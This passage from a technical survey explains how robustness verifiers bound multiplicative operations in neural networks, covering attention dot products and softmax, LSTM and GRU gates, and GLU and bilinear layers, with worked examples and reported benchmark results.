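max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

Verifiers for ordinary networks have long bounded a ReLU from below by a line αt, with any slope α between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, which is the plane above with λ = 1 − α. On the upper side, min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Because the ReLU is subtracted, replacing it with its lower line gives an upper bound. The ReLU form lets verifiers use existing methods to choose α, though the planes themselves were already known.

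BuFFeT has two variants. The optimising variant tunes every α by gradient, as above. The rule-based variant reuses a rule for ReLUs. For a ReLU with input range [l, u], the rule sets α = 0 if |l| > |u| and α = 1 if |u| > |l|, which minimises the area between the ReLU's upper and lower lines.

For a product, this rule always produces a tie, which the published rule does not cover. Over the box of the two factors, L₂ − L₁ is zero at the centre, w_x w_y at the corner where both factors are largest and −w_x w_y at the corner where both are smallest, so the two sides are equal whatever the ranges. In the running example, L₂ − L₁ is 4x + 2y − 8, which ranges from −8 to 8. The tie is expected because both planes enclose the same volume.

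From the second attention layer on, the verifier might break the tie by computing the range of L₂ − L₁ from the linear bounds on query and key, which would exclude corners of the box that no input reaches. The lower and upper bounds of a query coordinate are different functions in those layers and need not mirror each other. In the first layer the tie would remain, because queries and keys are exact linear functions of the embeddings, which vary symmetrically around their original values, so L₂ − L₁ varies symmetrically around zero. But the formulas that Liu and colleagues print use the plain box, so a program that followed them could differ from the 2020 verifier only through rounding or by choosing the other plane when there is a tie. The results of the rule-based variant are therefore weak evidence that the area rule picks good planes for products.

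The optimising variant has no such problem. Liu and colleagues compared both variants with the 2020 verifier on ten models: transformers with one, two, three and six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, each trained once on SST and once on Yelp. Each model had 140 tasks, and each task was to find the largest radius within which one word's embedding can move without changing the answer. With one layer, all three methods performed about the same. In the best cases with six layers, the certified radius grew by 3.6 times with optimisation and 1.8 times with the rule. The best gain on TinyBERT was about 2.7 times.

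The rule-based variant did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, which used the six-layer Yelp model and TinyBERT. The optimising variant did worse on only one task, which used the three-layer Yelp model. Setting every α to 0 reproduces the baseline, so the search could have avoided this by starting there and keeping the best bound it found. The published runs started from random weights instead, and in one example the search needed about 600 steps to match the baseline's margin. Starting from the baseline's planes is listed as future work.

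Optimisation is also slow. On the six-layer SST model, the average task took 11 seconds with the fixed planes, 13 with the rule and 974 with optimisation. Across all models, optimisation took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope gives each neuron a single linear expression in shared noise symbols, each ranging over [−1, 1], instead of two linear bounds. Two neurons that depend on the same part of the input contain the same symbol, which preserves the dependence between them. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced the verifier DeepT, which uses this representation with its own rules for the dot product and the softmax.

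To multiply two zonotopes, write each factor as its midpoint plus noise and expand the product. If the factors are independent, x = c_x + (w_x/2)ε₁ and y = c_y + (w_y/2)ε₂, and therefore

xy = c_x c_y + (c_y w_x/2) ε₁ + (c_x w_y/2) ε₂ + (w_x w_y/4) ε₁ε₂

Every term except the last is linear in the symbols. The product ε₁ε₂ lies in [−1, 1], so a new symbol can replace it. The result encloses the surface between two parallel planes, each w_x w_y/4 away from it at the centre. These planes are equal mixtures of the McCormick planes, so for independent factors this rule fixes the weights that GenBaB and BuFFeT tune at λ = μ = 1/2.

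Shared symbols can tighten the bound when the factors are related. With x = 2 + r and y = 2r, the product z = xy expands to 4r + 2r². Since r² lies in [0, 1], 2r² can be written as 1 + η for a new symbol η in [−1, 1]. The 4r terms cancel in z − 2y, leaving 1 + η, whose minimum is 0, the true value. McCormick's inequalities gave −2, as would a cruder rule that placed r² in [−1, 1].

Collecting terms before bounding them helps even more in a dot product. The query (a, −a) and the key (b, b) have the score ab − ab, which is always zero, but bounding each product with a separate envelope allows anything from −2 to 2. If the verifier expands the whole dot product first, the coefficients of ab cancel and the zonotope gives exactly zero. In general, the verifier has to track all pairs of symbols, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols.

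DeepT also extends the classical zonotope to perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance or in the sum of absolute changes. A classical zonotope would have to enclose a Euclidean ball in a box, and in 256 dimensions the corners of that box are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that DeepT certifies radii 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier verifier.

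DeepT does not keep that advantage in every setting. Shi and colleagues compared it with their own verifier on four small vision transformers, letting each pixel move independently by up to 1/255. They used 300 robustness properties that linear bound propagation with fixed relaxations had failed to prove and an attack had failed to refute. DeepT proved 2, while their verifier proved 22 with tuned relaxations alone and 242 when it also split ranges. DeepT's extension to other norms does not help here because the input set is already a box. Shi and colleagues' verifier also tunes relaxations other than the product planes, so the 22 proofs cannot be credited to those planes alone.

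### Making the weights sum to one

Softmax weights sum to one, but separate bounds on each weight do not enforce this. Suppose a head attends to three positions whose scores each range over [−0.5, 0.5], and the values there are fixed at 10, 11 and 14. Each weight then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. A verifier that keeps only these ranges must allow all three weights to be 0.155 at once, so its lower bound on the output is 35 · 0.155 ≈ 5.4, even though a weighted average of 10, 11 and 14 cannot be below 10. Adding a positive constant to all the values makes the bound even looser, although the weights are no more uncertain than before.

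*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) fixes this by taking the weight with the widest range and replacing it with one minus the sum of the others. This equation is linear, so linear bound propagation can use it without further relaxation. In the example, the three ranges are equally wide, so any of the weights can be replaced. Replacing the weight on 11 raises the lower bound on the output to 10.9, replacing the one on 10 gives 10.8, and replacing the one on 14 gives just under 10. The bound depends on the choice because the replaced weight is no longer held to its own range. One minus the sum of two weights, each between 0.155 and 0.576, can be anything from −0.15 to 0.69.

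Shao and colleagues verified models that read text in photographs. The substitution raised the share of certified images on all six datasets for both a vision transformer and a recurrent model with an attention decoder. They never saw it worsen results.

An exact answer exists if the values are fixed and the scores vary independently in their ranges. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, minimise the weighted average

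( Σⱼ cⱼ e^(sⱼ) ) / ( Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) )

over all scores in the box. With every score but one held fixed, the average only rises or only falls as that score grows, so the minimum lies at a corner of the box. A head with K positions has 2^K corners, but few of them matter. To make the average small, the smallest values should get the highest scores. The verifier therefore sorts the values, gives the m smallest their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every m from 0 to K. In the example the four candidates are 11.67, 11.06, 11.04 and 11.67, so the minimum is 11.04.

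In a real attention head, the values vary too. Because softmax weights are never negative, Rezazadeh and Davoodi can replace each value's contribution to the margin with its lower bound, then solve the resulting problem exactly. This avoids using planes to bound the weight-value product, but it discards each value's dependence on the input. Ordinary linear bound propagation keeps some of that dependence, so for complete transformer blocks they compute both bounds and use the higher one.

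Their tests on small attention models show that the way softmax is bounded can make a large difference. For images of handwritten zeros and ones cut into 16 patches, with each pixel changing by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the exact softmax bound certified 77.8%. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. For complete blocks with a feed-forward part, trained on clothing images, the combined bound raised the share from 5.6% to 14.0% at the same radius.

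Tightening both the softmax and dot-product relaxations can improve bounds more than tightening either one. On a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, Liu and colleagues found that a tighter softmax relaxation improved the margin bound by 1.2%, BuFFeT by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. The test was small, and the optimiser ran for only 100 steps.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can compute a tighter bound from only the fixed coefficients and the separate score ranges. On synthetic attention rows with 128 positions, the gap between the bound and the best attack fell only from 0.68 with an earlier convex softmax relaxation to 0.54 with the exact bound. Part of the remaining gap comes from treating the scores as independent. All the scores in a row share one query, and raising them all by the same amount doesn't change the weights. If two scores both equal r, with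 r in [−0.5, 0.5], each weight is always exactly one half. But separate ranges let one score rise while the other falls, so the best possible bounds on each weight over those ranges are 0.27 and 0.73.

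## How are the gates of LSTM and GRU networks bounded?

In a recurrent gate, at least one of the two factors is the output of an activation function. The forget gate of an LSTM multiplies the old cell value, giving σ(x)·y, where x is the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid. The other two products in each unit have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). A verifier can bound the sigmoid and the tanh by lines and then bound their product by McCormick planes. Alternatively, it can treat the whole expression as one surface over x and y and look for planes that bound it from above and below.

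### Two steps or one

When x and y both lie in [0, 2], the sigmoid in σ(x)·tanh(y) lies in [0.5, 0.881] and the tanh in [0, 0.964]. At the centre of the box, where x = y = 1, the true value of the product is 0.557.

The two-step route first bounds each activation from above by its tangent at 1. It then puts these tangents into a McCormick plane. The better of the two upper planes becomes

0.604 + 0.190(x − 1) + 0.210(y − 1)

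This plane touches the surface nowhere. The tangents are exact only at x = 1 and y = 1, while the McCormick plane is exact only at x = 0 or y = 2, so at every point at least one step adds an error. The plane stays at least 0.03 above the surface, and a verifier that looked at the surface as a whole could lower it. The tangent plane at the centre,

0.557 + 0.150(x − 1) + 0.307(y − 1)

also lies above the surface on the whole box, and it has no error at the centre.

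The one-step route does not improve the lower bound here, because both routes can produce the plane 0.241y and no sound plane is higher at the centre. The volume between two planes is the area of the box times their distance at the centre, so it is 1.45 for the two-step route and 1.26 for the one-step route, 13% less.

The drawback is that the best planes no longer have a simple formula. Unlike xy, σ(x)·tanh(y) curves along the edges of the box, so checking a plane at the four corners is not enough. The verifiers below differ mainly in how they find their planes.

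### POPQORN: gradient descent for every product

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first verifier to give guarantees for recurrent networks. Like CROWN, it works backwards from the output. At the last time step, it replaces σ(x)·tanh(c), where c is the new cell value, with a plane in x and c. It then writes c as the sum of the forget-gate and input-gate products, replaces each product with a plane, and continues to the previous time step. A binary search then finds the certified radius.

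POPQORN finds each plane by solving a small constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. Running it on 1,000 images using a server with 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 time steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images of handwritten digits into strips, one per time step, and let every pixel in every strip change. The table compares the average certified radius with the average size of the smallest change that an attack found. All networks have 32 hidden units.

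| Time steps | Plain RNN, certified | Plain RNN, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The true radius lies between the certified radius and the attack's, and the gap is wide. The LSTM's certified radius is 8% of the attack's at 4 steps and 3% at 14. The plain RNN, which has a tanh and no products, has a slightly lower percentage at every length, so in these tests the gate products did not make the bounds looser relative to the attack.

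### PROVER: sample, fit, correct

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER, which replaces the gradient descent with a linear program. To find a lower plane Ax + By + C, PROVER draws 100 random points from the box. It then chooses A, B and C to minimize the total gap between the surface and the plane, while keeping the plane at or below the surface at every sampled point. The linear program has only three unknowns, so a solver solves it quickly.

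A plane fitted to samples may still rise above the surface between or beyond them. On the box [0, 2]², for example, a lower plane is sound exactly when it is sound at the four corners, and random points practically never include a corner. PROVER therefore computes the smallest value of

F(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (Ax + By + C)

over the whole box and lowers the plane by the amount of the worst violation. It can find this minimum exactly because a smooth function on a box takes its minimum at a corner, at a stationary point of an edge, or at a stationary point inside. The edges lead to quadratic equations. Inside the box, setting both derivatives to zero and eliminating tanh(y) leaves one equation for s = σ(x):

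s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0

The verifier evaluates F at all these candidates and at the corners. For σ(x)·y, it can skip the interior because the surface is a saddle at every point.

PROVER can fit five lower and five upper planes. For each set, it fits one plane to samples from the whole box and one to samples from each of the four triangles formed by the box's diagonals. Every plane is a valid bound on the whole box. PROVER then takes a weighted average of the five planes in each set and tunes the weights by gradient descent to suit the rest of the network. Later verifiers do the same with the McCormick planes in attention.

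Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on a one-layer MNIST LSTM with 7 time steps. When only the first strip of the image could change, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with fixed planes and 348 with tuned ones, while POPQORN took 2,160. Both PROVER variants also certified larger radii at every position, though the comparison used only ten images. With 4 time steps and every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01, tuning helped most with stacked layers. Fixed planes certified 89% of images for one LSTM layer, 73% for two and 65% for three, while tuned planes certified 91%, 92% and 95%. PROVER also handled speech classifiers and a motion-sensor classifier with four layers of 256 units. Shao and colleagues later reused its planes for the LSTM layers of their text-recognition models.

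### Cert-RNN: parallel planes

Cert-RNN, by Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), propagates a zonotope through the network, as DeepT does for transformers. Its upper and lower planes for a gate product must therefore be parallel, and a new noise symbol covers the distance between them. The verifier computes the planes from formulas for different cases, without a search.

Requiring the two planes to be parallel barely loosens the bounds on the example box. Parallel planes about 0.32 apart enclose the surface, and the best unrestricted pair is also 0.32 apart at the centre, to two decimals. However, the requirement prevents the verifier from tuning the upper and lower planes separately for the final bound.

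Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on eight plain RNNs and nine LSTMs trained on sequences of pen strokes, and on smaller sets of models for three other datasets. Cert-RNN certified larger radii in every case. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that it was also at least 19 times faster. POPQORN can handle changes to all time steps at once, as it does in its MNIST test, although Du and colleagues state that it cannot.

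*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach by carrying a second zonotope alongside the first and taking the tighter of the two ranges for each neuron. In its experiments, this multiplied the share of certified inputs by up to 2.18 when every time step could change.

### DeepPrism: volume and surface area

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, start from the solid between the two planes, a box-shaped column with slanted ends. They criticise PROVER for fitting the upper and lower planes independently. Their verifier, DeepPrism, solves for both in one linear program and minimises

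α · height + (1 − α) · tilt

Here height is the distance between the planes at the centre of the box, which determines the volume. Tilt, a proxy for surface area, is the sum of how far each plane's heights at the four corners differ from its height at the centre. A search over α gave 0.674.

Solving for both planes together is equivalent to solving for each separately, because no constraint links them and each term of the objective involves only one plane. The penalty on tilt is the real addition, since PROVER's total gap already approximates the volume that the objective's other term measures.

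That penalty strongly favours flat planes. If a plane changes by p from the centre to the edge of the box in the x direction and by q in the y direction, its four corner differences add up to 4·max(|p|, |q|). Tilting a lower plane can raise its centre by at most |p| + |q| above a flat plane at the surface's lowest value. Tilting can therefore improve the objective only if α exceeds 2/3, and at α = 0.674 it does so only when |p| and |q| are within about 7% of each other. On the box [0, 2]², the best lower plane under the printed objective is the constant 0, although 0.241y is also sound and is nowhere lower. The formula as printed therefore does not explain the gains that Lin and colleagues measured.

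Those gains are large on MNIST. The table gives the percentage of images certified with one plane per side when every pixel can change by 0.012. Each figure comes from 100 random test images, and a proof that took over 120 seconds counted as a failure.

| Time steps | Hidden units | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
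| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took 1.8 to 6.2 seconds per image, slightly longer than PROVER and much less than RNN-Guard. The other datasets show smaller differences:

| Dataset | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech Commands, 35 spoken words | −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 |
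| Free Spoken Digit Dataset, 10 digits | −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, 2 classes | 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 84 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, 2 classes | 0.07 | 39 | 48 | 59 |

The lead over PROVER is at most 3 points on speech, which is small for a test of this size, and reaches 11 points on film reviews.

DeepPrism can also tune a mixture of several planes, as PROVER does. Lin and colleagues report that the two verifiers then differ little, because the tuning makes up for a poor starting plane. The choice of candidate planes matters more. With a two-layer MNIST model and a radius of 0.02, planes fitted to four triangles certified 20% of images in 22 seconds, planes fitted to four rectangles certified 54% in 22 seconds, and planes fitted to sixteen rectangles certified 64% in 38 seconds. For a one-layer model of the same width, all three schemes certified 23%. More candidates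 evidently help when errors pass through a second layer and there is more for the tuning to correct.

### Splitting the gates instead

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) keeps POPQORN's bounds and splits the ranges that enter the gates. Where a range crosses zero, the verifier splits it at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the activation and its bounding lines. It splits the five gates ranked highest by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output.

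They tested small MNIST LSTMs on the first 50 test images. For each image, they raised the radius from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until plain bound propagation failed, then checked whether splitting could prove robustness at that radius. The table shows how many of these failures splitting recovered.

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
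| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Splitting recovered some images in every configuration. But a recovery may mean a certified radius only 0.001 larger than before, so the number of recovered images does not measure how much the bounds improved. With 7 time steps, most failures remained because each additional step adds four relaxed gates while the number of splits stays limited.

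### The GRU's weighted average

A GRU computes its new state as

(1 − z)·n + z·h

where n is the candidate state, h the old state and z the update gate. (Some versions swap z and 1 − z, which makes no difference to a verifier.) The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between n and h. A verifier that bounds the two products independently can lose this fact.

Suppose z lies in [0, 1] and both n and h lie in [1, 2]. The new state, (1 − z)·n + z·h, then lies in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives each product the range [0, 2] and the sum the range [0, 4], because it allows both weights to be 0 or both to be 1. Rewriting the state as n + z·(h − n) leaves one product. The difference h − n lies in [−1, 1], and so does its product with z. This gives the sum the range [0, 3], which is narrower than [0, 4] but still three times as wide as the true range.

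Linear bounds reverse the ranking of the two forms. Since n ≥ 1 and 1 − z ≥ 0, the first product is at least 1 − z, and likewise the second is at least z. Both bounds are McCormick planes. When the verifier adds them, z cancels and the lower bound is 1. The matching upper planes, 2(1 − z) and 2z, add up to 2. The rewritten form has looser bounds. With n = h = 1 and z = 0.5, the McCormick envelope of z·(h − n) allows −0.5, so the state can appear as low as 0.5, and by the same argument as high as 2.5. Keeping both products is therefore better for linear bound propagation, provided that the verifier picks the right planes. The other McCormick planes add up to a lower bound of n + h − 2 and an upper bound of n + h − 1, which gives [0, 3] again.

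The cancellation also depends on keeping z as a separate variable. If a verifier instead encloses σ(v)·h and (1 − σ(v))·n as two separate surfaces, where v is the input of the update gate, it has to bound the sigmoid once from below and once from above. For v in [−2, 2], the closest pair of lines around the sigmoid is 0.055 apart at v = 0, so the lower bound on the state cannot exceed 0.945. The two-step route gives a tighter bound here because it adds up the coefficients of z before it relaxes the sigmoid.

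There is much less evidence on GRUs than on LSTMs. Ko and colleagues state bounds for GRUs, but their three experiments use plain RNNs and LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues say that PROVER extends easily to GRUs but test none, and Du and colleagues say that Cert-RNN applies to them directly. Lin and colleagues evaluate only LSTMs, and Lin and Hong list GRUs as future work. The exception is RNN-Guard, in which Zhang and colleagues treat GRUs alongside plain RNNs and LSTMs and bound each gate product by two planes. Their factor of 2.18 is the best case over all models, so it does not measure how well the method works on GRUs.

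Multiplicative gates also obstruct stability proofs in control engineering. To prove that a controlled machine returns to its set point after a disturbance, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps decreasing. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems with Gated Recurrent Neural Network-based Virtual Sensors* (2025) shows that the gates in GRUs and LSTMs violate a condition of the standard tests. To remove the product, the paper proposes a new cell that replaces the gate with an affine update (a linear function plus a constant) and keeps the tanh. The cell predicted as accurately as GRUs and LSTMs on one time-series benchmark, and the paper demonstrates the stability proof on a simplified boiler model. The matrix condition in this proof grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so the proof remains difficult for large networks.

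### What bounded gates buy

A sigmoid gate always lies between 0 and 1, however loose the bounds on its input are. So if the upper bound on an old cell value is too high by δ, multiplying by the forget gate leaves an error of at most δ. In an attention score, a key coordinate of 10 would turn the same error in the query into 10δ.

A gate's range has width at most 1, which also limits the error from the product itself. The worst error of the McCormick envelope is w_f·w_c/4, where w_f and w_c are the widths of the gate's and the cell value's ranges, so it never exceeds w_c/4. For a gate in [0.8, 0.9] and a cell value in [−1, 1], the error is at most 0.05. For σ(x)·tanh(y), where tanh(y) always lies between −1 and 1, the envelope of the product is off by at most 0.5 even without bounds on x and y, whereas the corresponding error in attention has no such limit.

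These limits are consistent with the POPQORN results, where LSTMs had certified radii at least as large as those of plain RNNs with 32 units. But the limits do not keep the total error small, because an LSTM's cell value can grow by up to 1 at every step, and the next step's weight matrices can enlarge any error in the hidden state before it reaches a gate again.

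## What changes when both factors come from the same input, as in GLU layers?

Each hidden unit of a GLU layer multiplies a gate φ(w·x) by a linear term v·x, where x is the input vector, φ is the activation function, and w and v are the unit's weight vectors. Because both factors depend on the same x, their values are correlated. A box that bounds each factor separately discards this correlation.

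### A square treated as a product

In the extreme case, the unit has no activation function and w equals v, so it multiplies a number x by itself. If x ranges over [−r, r], both factors have a range of width 2r, and the worst error of the McCormick envelope is (2r)²/4 = r² on each side. At x = 0 the envelope allows every z from −r² to r², although the true product is 0 and a square is never negative.

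Setting y = x in the four inequalities shows that the lower side is at fault. Both upper planes become z ≤ r², and no concave upper bound on x² is lower than that. The lower planes become

z ≥ 2rx − r²

z ≥ −2rx − r²

which are the tangents to the parabola at its two ends. The tangent at x = 0 would give z ≥ 0, but no mixture of the two planes produces it, because every mixture equals −r² at x = 0. Tuning the mixture by gradient, which works well for attention, can't improve this bound.

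A verifier can recover the connection by rewriting the product as a difference of squares:

uv = ( (u + v)² − (u − v)² ) / 4

Each square depends on a single number, so a tangent bounds it from below and a chord bounds it from above. For a lower bound on uv, the error at the centre of the ranges comes only from the chord above (u − v)². This error equals D²/16, where D is the width of the range of u − v, so it is zero when u = v.

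The trick also works for factors that are related but not equal. In the earlier example with x = 2 + t and y = 2t, for t in [−1, 1], McCormick's inequalities did not imply the valid constraint z ≥ 2y. Rescaling the factors to √2·x and y/√2 leaves their product unchanged and makes their difference 2√2 for every t, so D = 0. The tangent at t = 0 then gives z ≥ 4t, which is the same as z ≥ 2y because y = 2t.

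The gain does not require w = v, which is unlikely in trained layers. If each input coordinate can move by up to ε, the lower bound from the difference of squares has an error of ε²‖w − v‖₁²/4 at the centre, against ε²‖w‖₁‖v‖₁ for McCormick. If the entries of w and v are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, then in high dimensions ‖w − v‖₁ is about √2 times ‖w‖₁, which makes the error about half of McCormick's. The gain arises because even two unrelated weight vectors share every input coordinate, and most corners of the box of factor values would require some coordinates to be high for one factor and low for the other.

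### Bilinear layers as quadratic forms

If the layer has no activation function, a single matrix describes its whole effect on one output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, derive this matrix in order to read a network's computation off its weights. Hidden unit a computes

(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

An output direction, such as the difference between two class scores, gives each unit a weight u_a and adds up the results:

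Σₐ u_a (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀBx, with B = Σₐ u_a w_a v_aᵀ

Only the symmetric part of B, S = (B + Bᵀ)/2, affects the output xᵀBx. The remainder A = (B − Bᵀ)/2 changes sign when transposed, so xᵀAx equals its own negative and must be zero. Because S is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1, so the output equals Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)². Biases can be included by adding a coordinate to x that is always 1.

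As an example, a layer has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden units, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and 2x₂(x₁ + x₂), whose sum is the output. The entries of S are all 1, so the output is (x₁ + x₂)², which ranges over [0, 4]. All four factors range over [−2, 2], and separate McCormick envelopes for the two products give a lower bound of −8. Even using the exact minimum of each unit, −1 and −0.5, would give a bound of −1.5. To obtain the true minimum of 0, the verifier has to add the products before bounding them.

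For inputs in a single Euclidean ball, a verifier can compute the exact maximum of such an output. Write x = x₀ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. The output is then

q(δ) = δᵀSδ + 2cᵀδ + q₀, with c = Sx₀ and q₀ = x₀ᵀSx₀

Optimisers call the maximisation of q over the ball a trust-region problem. To prove that q never exceeds a number t, it is enough to find a multiplier μ ≥ 0 such that

t − q(δ) ≥ μ(ρ² − ‖δ‖²) for every δ

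because the right-hand side is nonnegative inside the ball. The S-lemma, a classical theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, guarantees the converse: if t is a valid upper bound, such a μ exists, even when q has many peaks and valleys. The smallest t that has a certificate is therefore the true maximum. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors it is the smallest value of

q₀ + μρ² + Σᵢ cᵢ²/(μ − λᵢ)

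over all μ that are nonnegative and larger than every eigenvalue (in special cases, the value approached at the edge of that range). This is a convex function of one variable, so the search is easy. For the output (x₁ + x₂)² around x₀ = (1, 0) with ρ = 0.5, the function is 1 + 0.25μ + 2/(μ − 2), and its minimum is about 2.91. A direct check agrees: x₁ + x₂ can reach at most 1 + 0.5·√2 ≈ 1.707, whose square is 2.91.

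A box has one constraint per coordinate. The verifier can give each constraint its own multiplier, and the resulting certificate is sound, but the S-lemma covers only a single constraint. Consider

q = −(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

with each variable in [−1, 1]. Since q is linear in each variable, it reaches its maximum at a corner, where it equals either −3 or 1. The best certificate of this kind proves only q ≤ 1.5, through the identity

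1.5 − q = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ½(3 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²)

The bound is never reached, because that would require a corner whose coordinates add up to zero, and three numbers that are each 1 or −1 cannot sum to zero.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, notes the same contrast for the convex relaxation behind these certificates. The relaxation is exact for a quadratic over one ball. For a bilinear objective xᵀBy over boxes, where x and y vary separately, it overestimates the maximum by at most a factor of the Grothendieck constant, which is below 1.79. This guarantee does not extend to every xᵀBx, so a shared input can make the guarantee worse even though it makes the true range smaller.

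*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prevailing design of recent language models, in which root-mean-square normalisation precedes each feed-forward layer. This operation divides a vector by its length (plus a small constant under the root) and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. The layer's input therefore lies in the same ellipsoid for every prompt, and rescaling turns that ellipsoid into a ball. If the feed-forward layer is bilinear, an eigenvalue computation would give an upper limit on any chosen output that holds for every prompt. A robustness proof needs more than this, because it concerns only prompts close to a given one.

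### Adding the activation function

With ReGLU, the output is piecewise quadratic. For each combination of gate signs, it is a quadratic form whose matrix sums only over the units with a positive gate input. Each combination therefore gives a quadratic problem, rather than the linear one that a single-layer ReLU network would give. The sign conditions also cut the input set with one plane per undecided gate. Even if the input set was a ball, these cuts remove parts of it, so a certificate with one multiplier is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

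*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use SwiGLU. SwiGLU's gate function, Swish, has no upper limit, unlike the sigmoid in the original GLU. Swish never falls below about −0.28 and GELU never below about −0.17, but for large positive inputs both are almost equal to the input.

The table shows how this affects the product when the gate's input and the second factor both range over [−4, 4]. The last column lists the worst error of the McCormick envelope given the gate's exact range.

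| Layer | Range of the gate | Worst error of the product |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | 0.02 to 0.98 | 1.9 |
| ReGLU | 0 to 4 | 8.0 |
| GEGLU | −0.17 to 4.00 | 8.3 |
| SwiGLU | −0.28 to 3.93 | 8.4 |
| Bilinear | −4 to 4 | 16.0 |

If both ranges double to [−8, 8], the error for GLU roughly doubles to 4, while the error for SwiGLU roughly quadruples to 33. Normalisation limits the gate's input, because a linear function of a vector in a fixed ellipsoid is bounded, but the limit depends on the trained weights and may be large.

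The factors remain correlated after the activation. With w = v, a SwiGLU unit computes u²σ(u), where u = w·x. This is never negative, yet a box over the two factors allows values down to −15.7 when u ranges over [−4, 4]. When w and v differ, the unit's output is a surface over w·x and v·x. The one-step method for recurrent gates, which looks for planes above and below the whole surface, could bound it. However, the verifiers that use this method work over a box, so they would also need to restrict the surface to the pairs (w·x, v·x) that x can produce.

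Designers could make the layer easier to bound by choosing a gate with an upper limit. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) replaced Swish with c·tanh(u)/cosh(u), where c is a constant. This function rises to a peak and then falls back toward zero as u grows. They trained paired language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, with three pairs at each size. With the new gate, the loss on held-out text was 0.11% lower than with SwiGLU at the smaller size and 0.12% higher at the larger one. The new gate stays between −c/2 and c/2, so the envelope's error cannot exceed c/4 times the width of the second factor's range.

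The gate has to be bounded from the start of training. When Ge and colleagues capped the positive side of Swish in trained models, the loss rose by 0.03 in a model with 9 million parameters and by 0.12 in one with 30 million. Removing the positive side raised the loss by 0.40 and 0.96, respectively. Both changes raised the loss more in the larger model, and models of practical size are hundreds of times larger than that.

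A bilinear layer is a GLU layer without the activation, so the exact methods for quadratic forms apply to it. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers match SwiGLU's loss when trained for the same time and do slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. One of their image classifiers has an embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, so the margin between any two classes is exactly a quadratic form. With ten digit classes, solving nine trust-region problems, one for each competing class, would show whether the classification stays the same throughout a Euclidean ball around an image. Pearce and colleagues use the eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples but give no certified radii.

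### Verification results for GLU layers

Very little published work verifies GLU layers, although the tools can process them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the main successor of CROWN, lists multiplication, division, ReLU and tanh among the supported operations. A SwiGLU layer needs only multiplication, a sigmoid and matrix products. Support for an operation means that the tool has a sound relaxation for it, but the bounds may still be loose.

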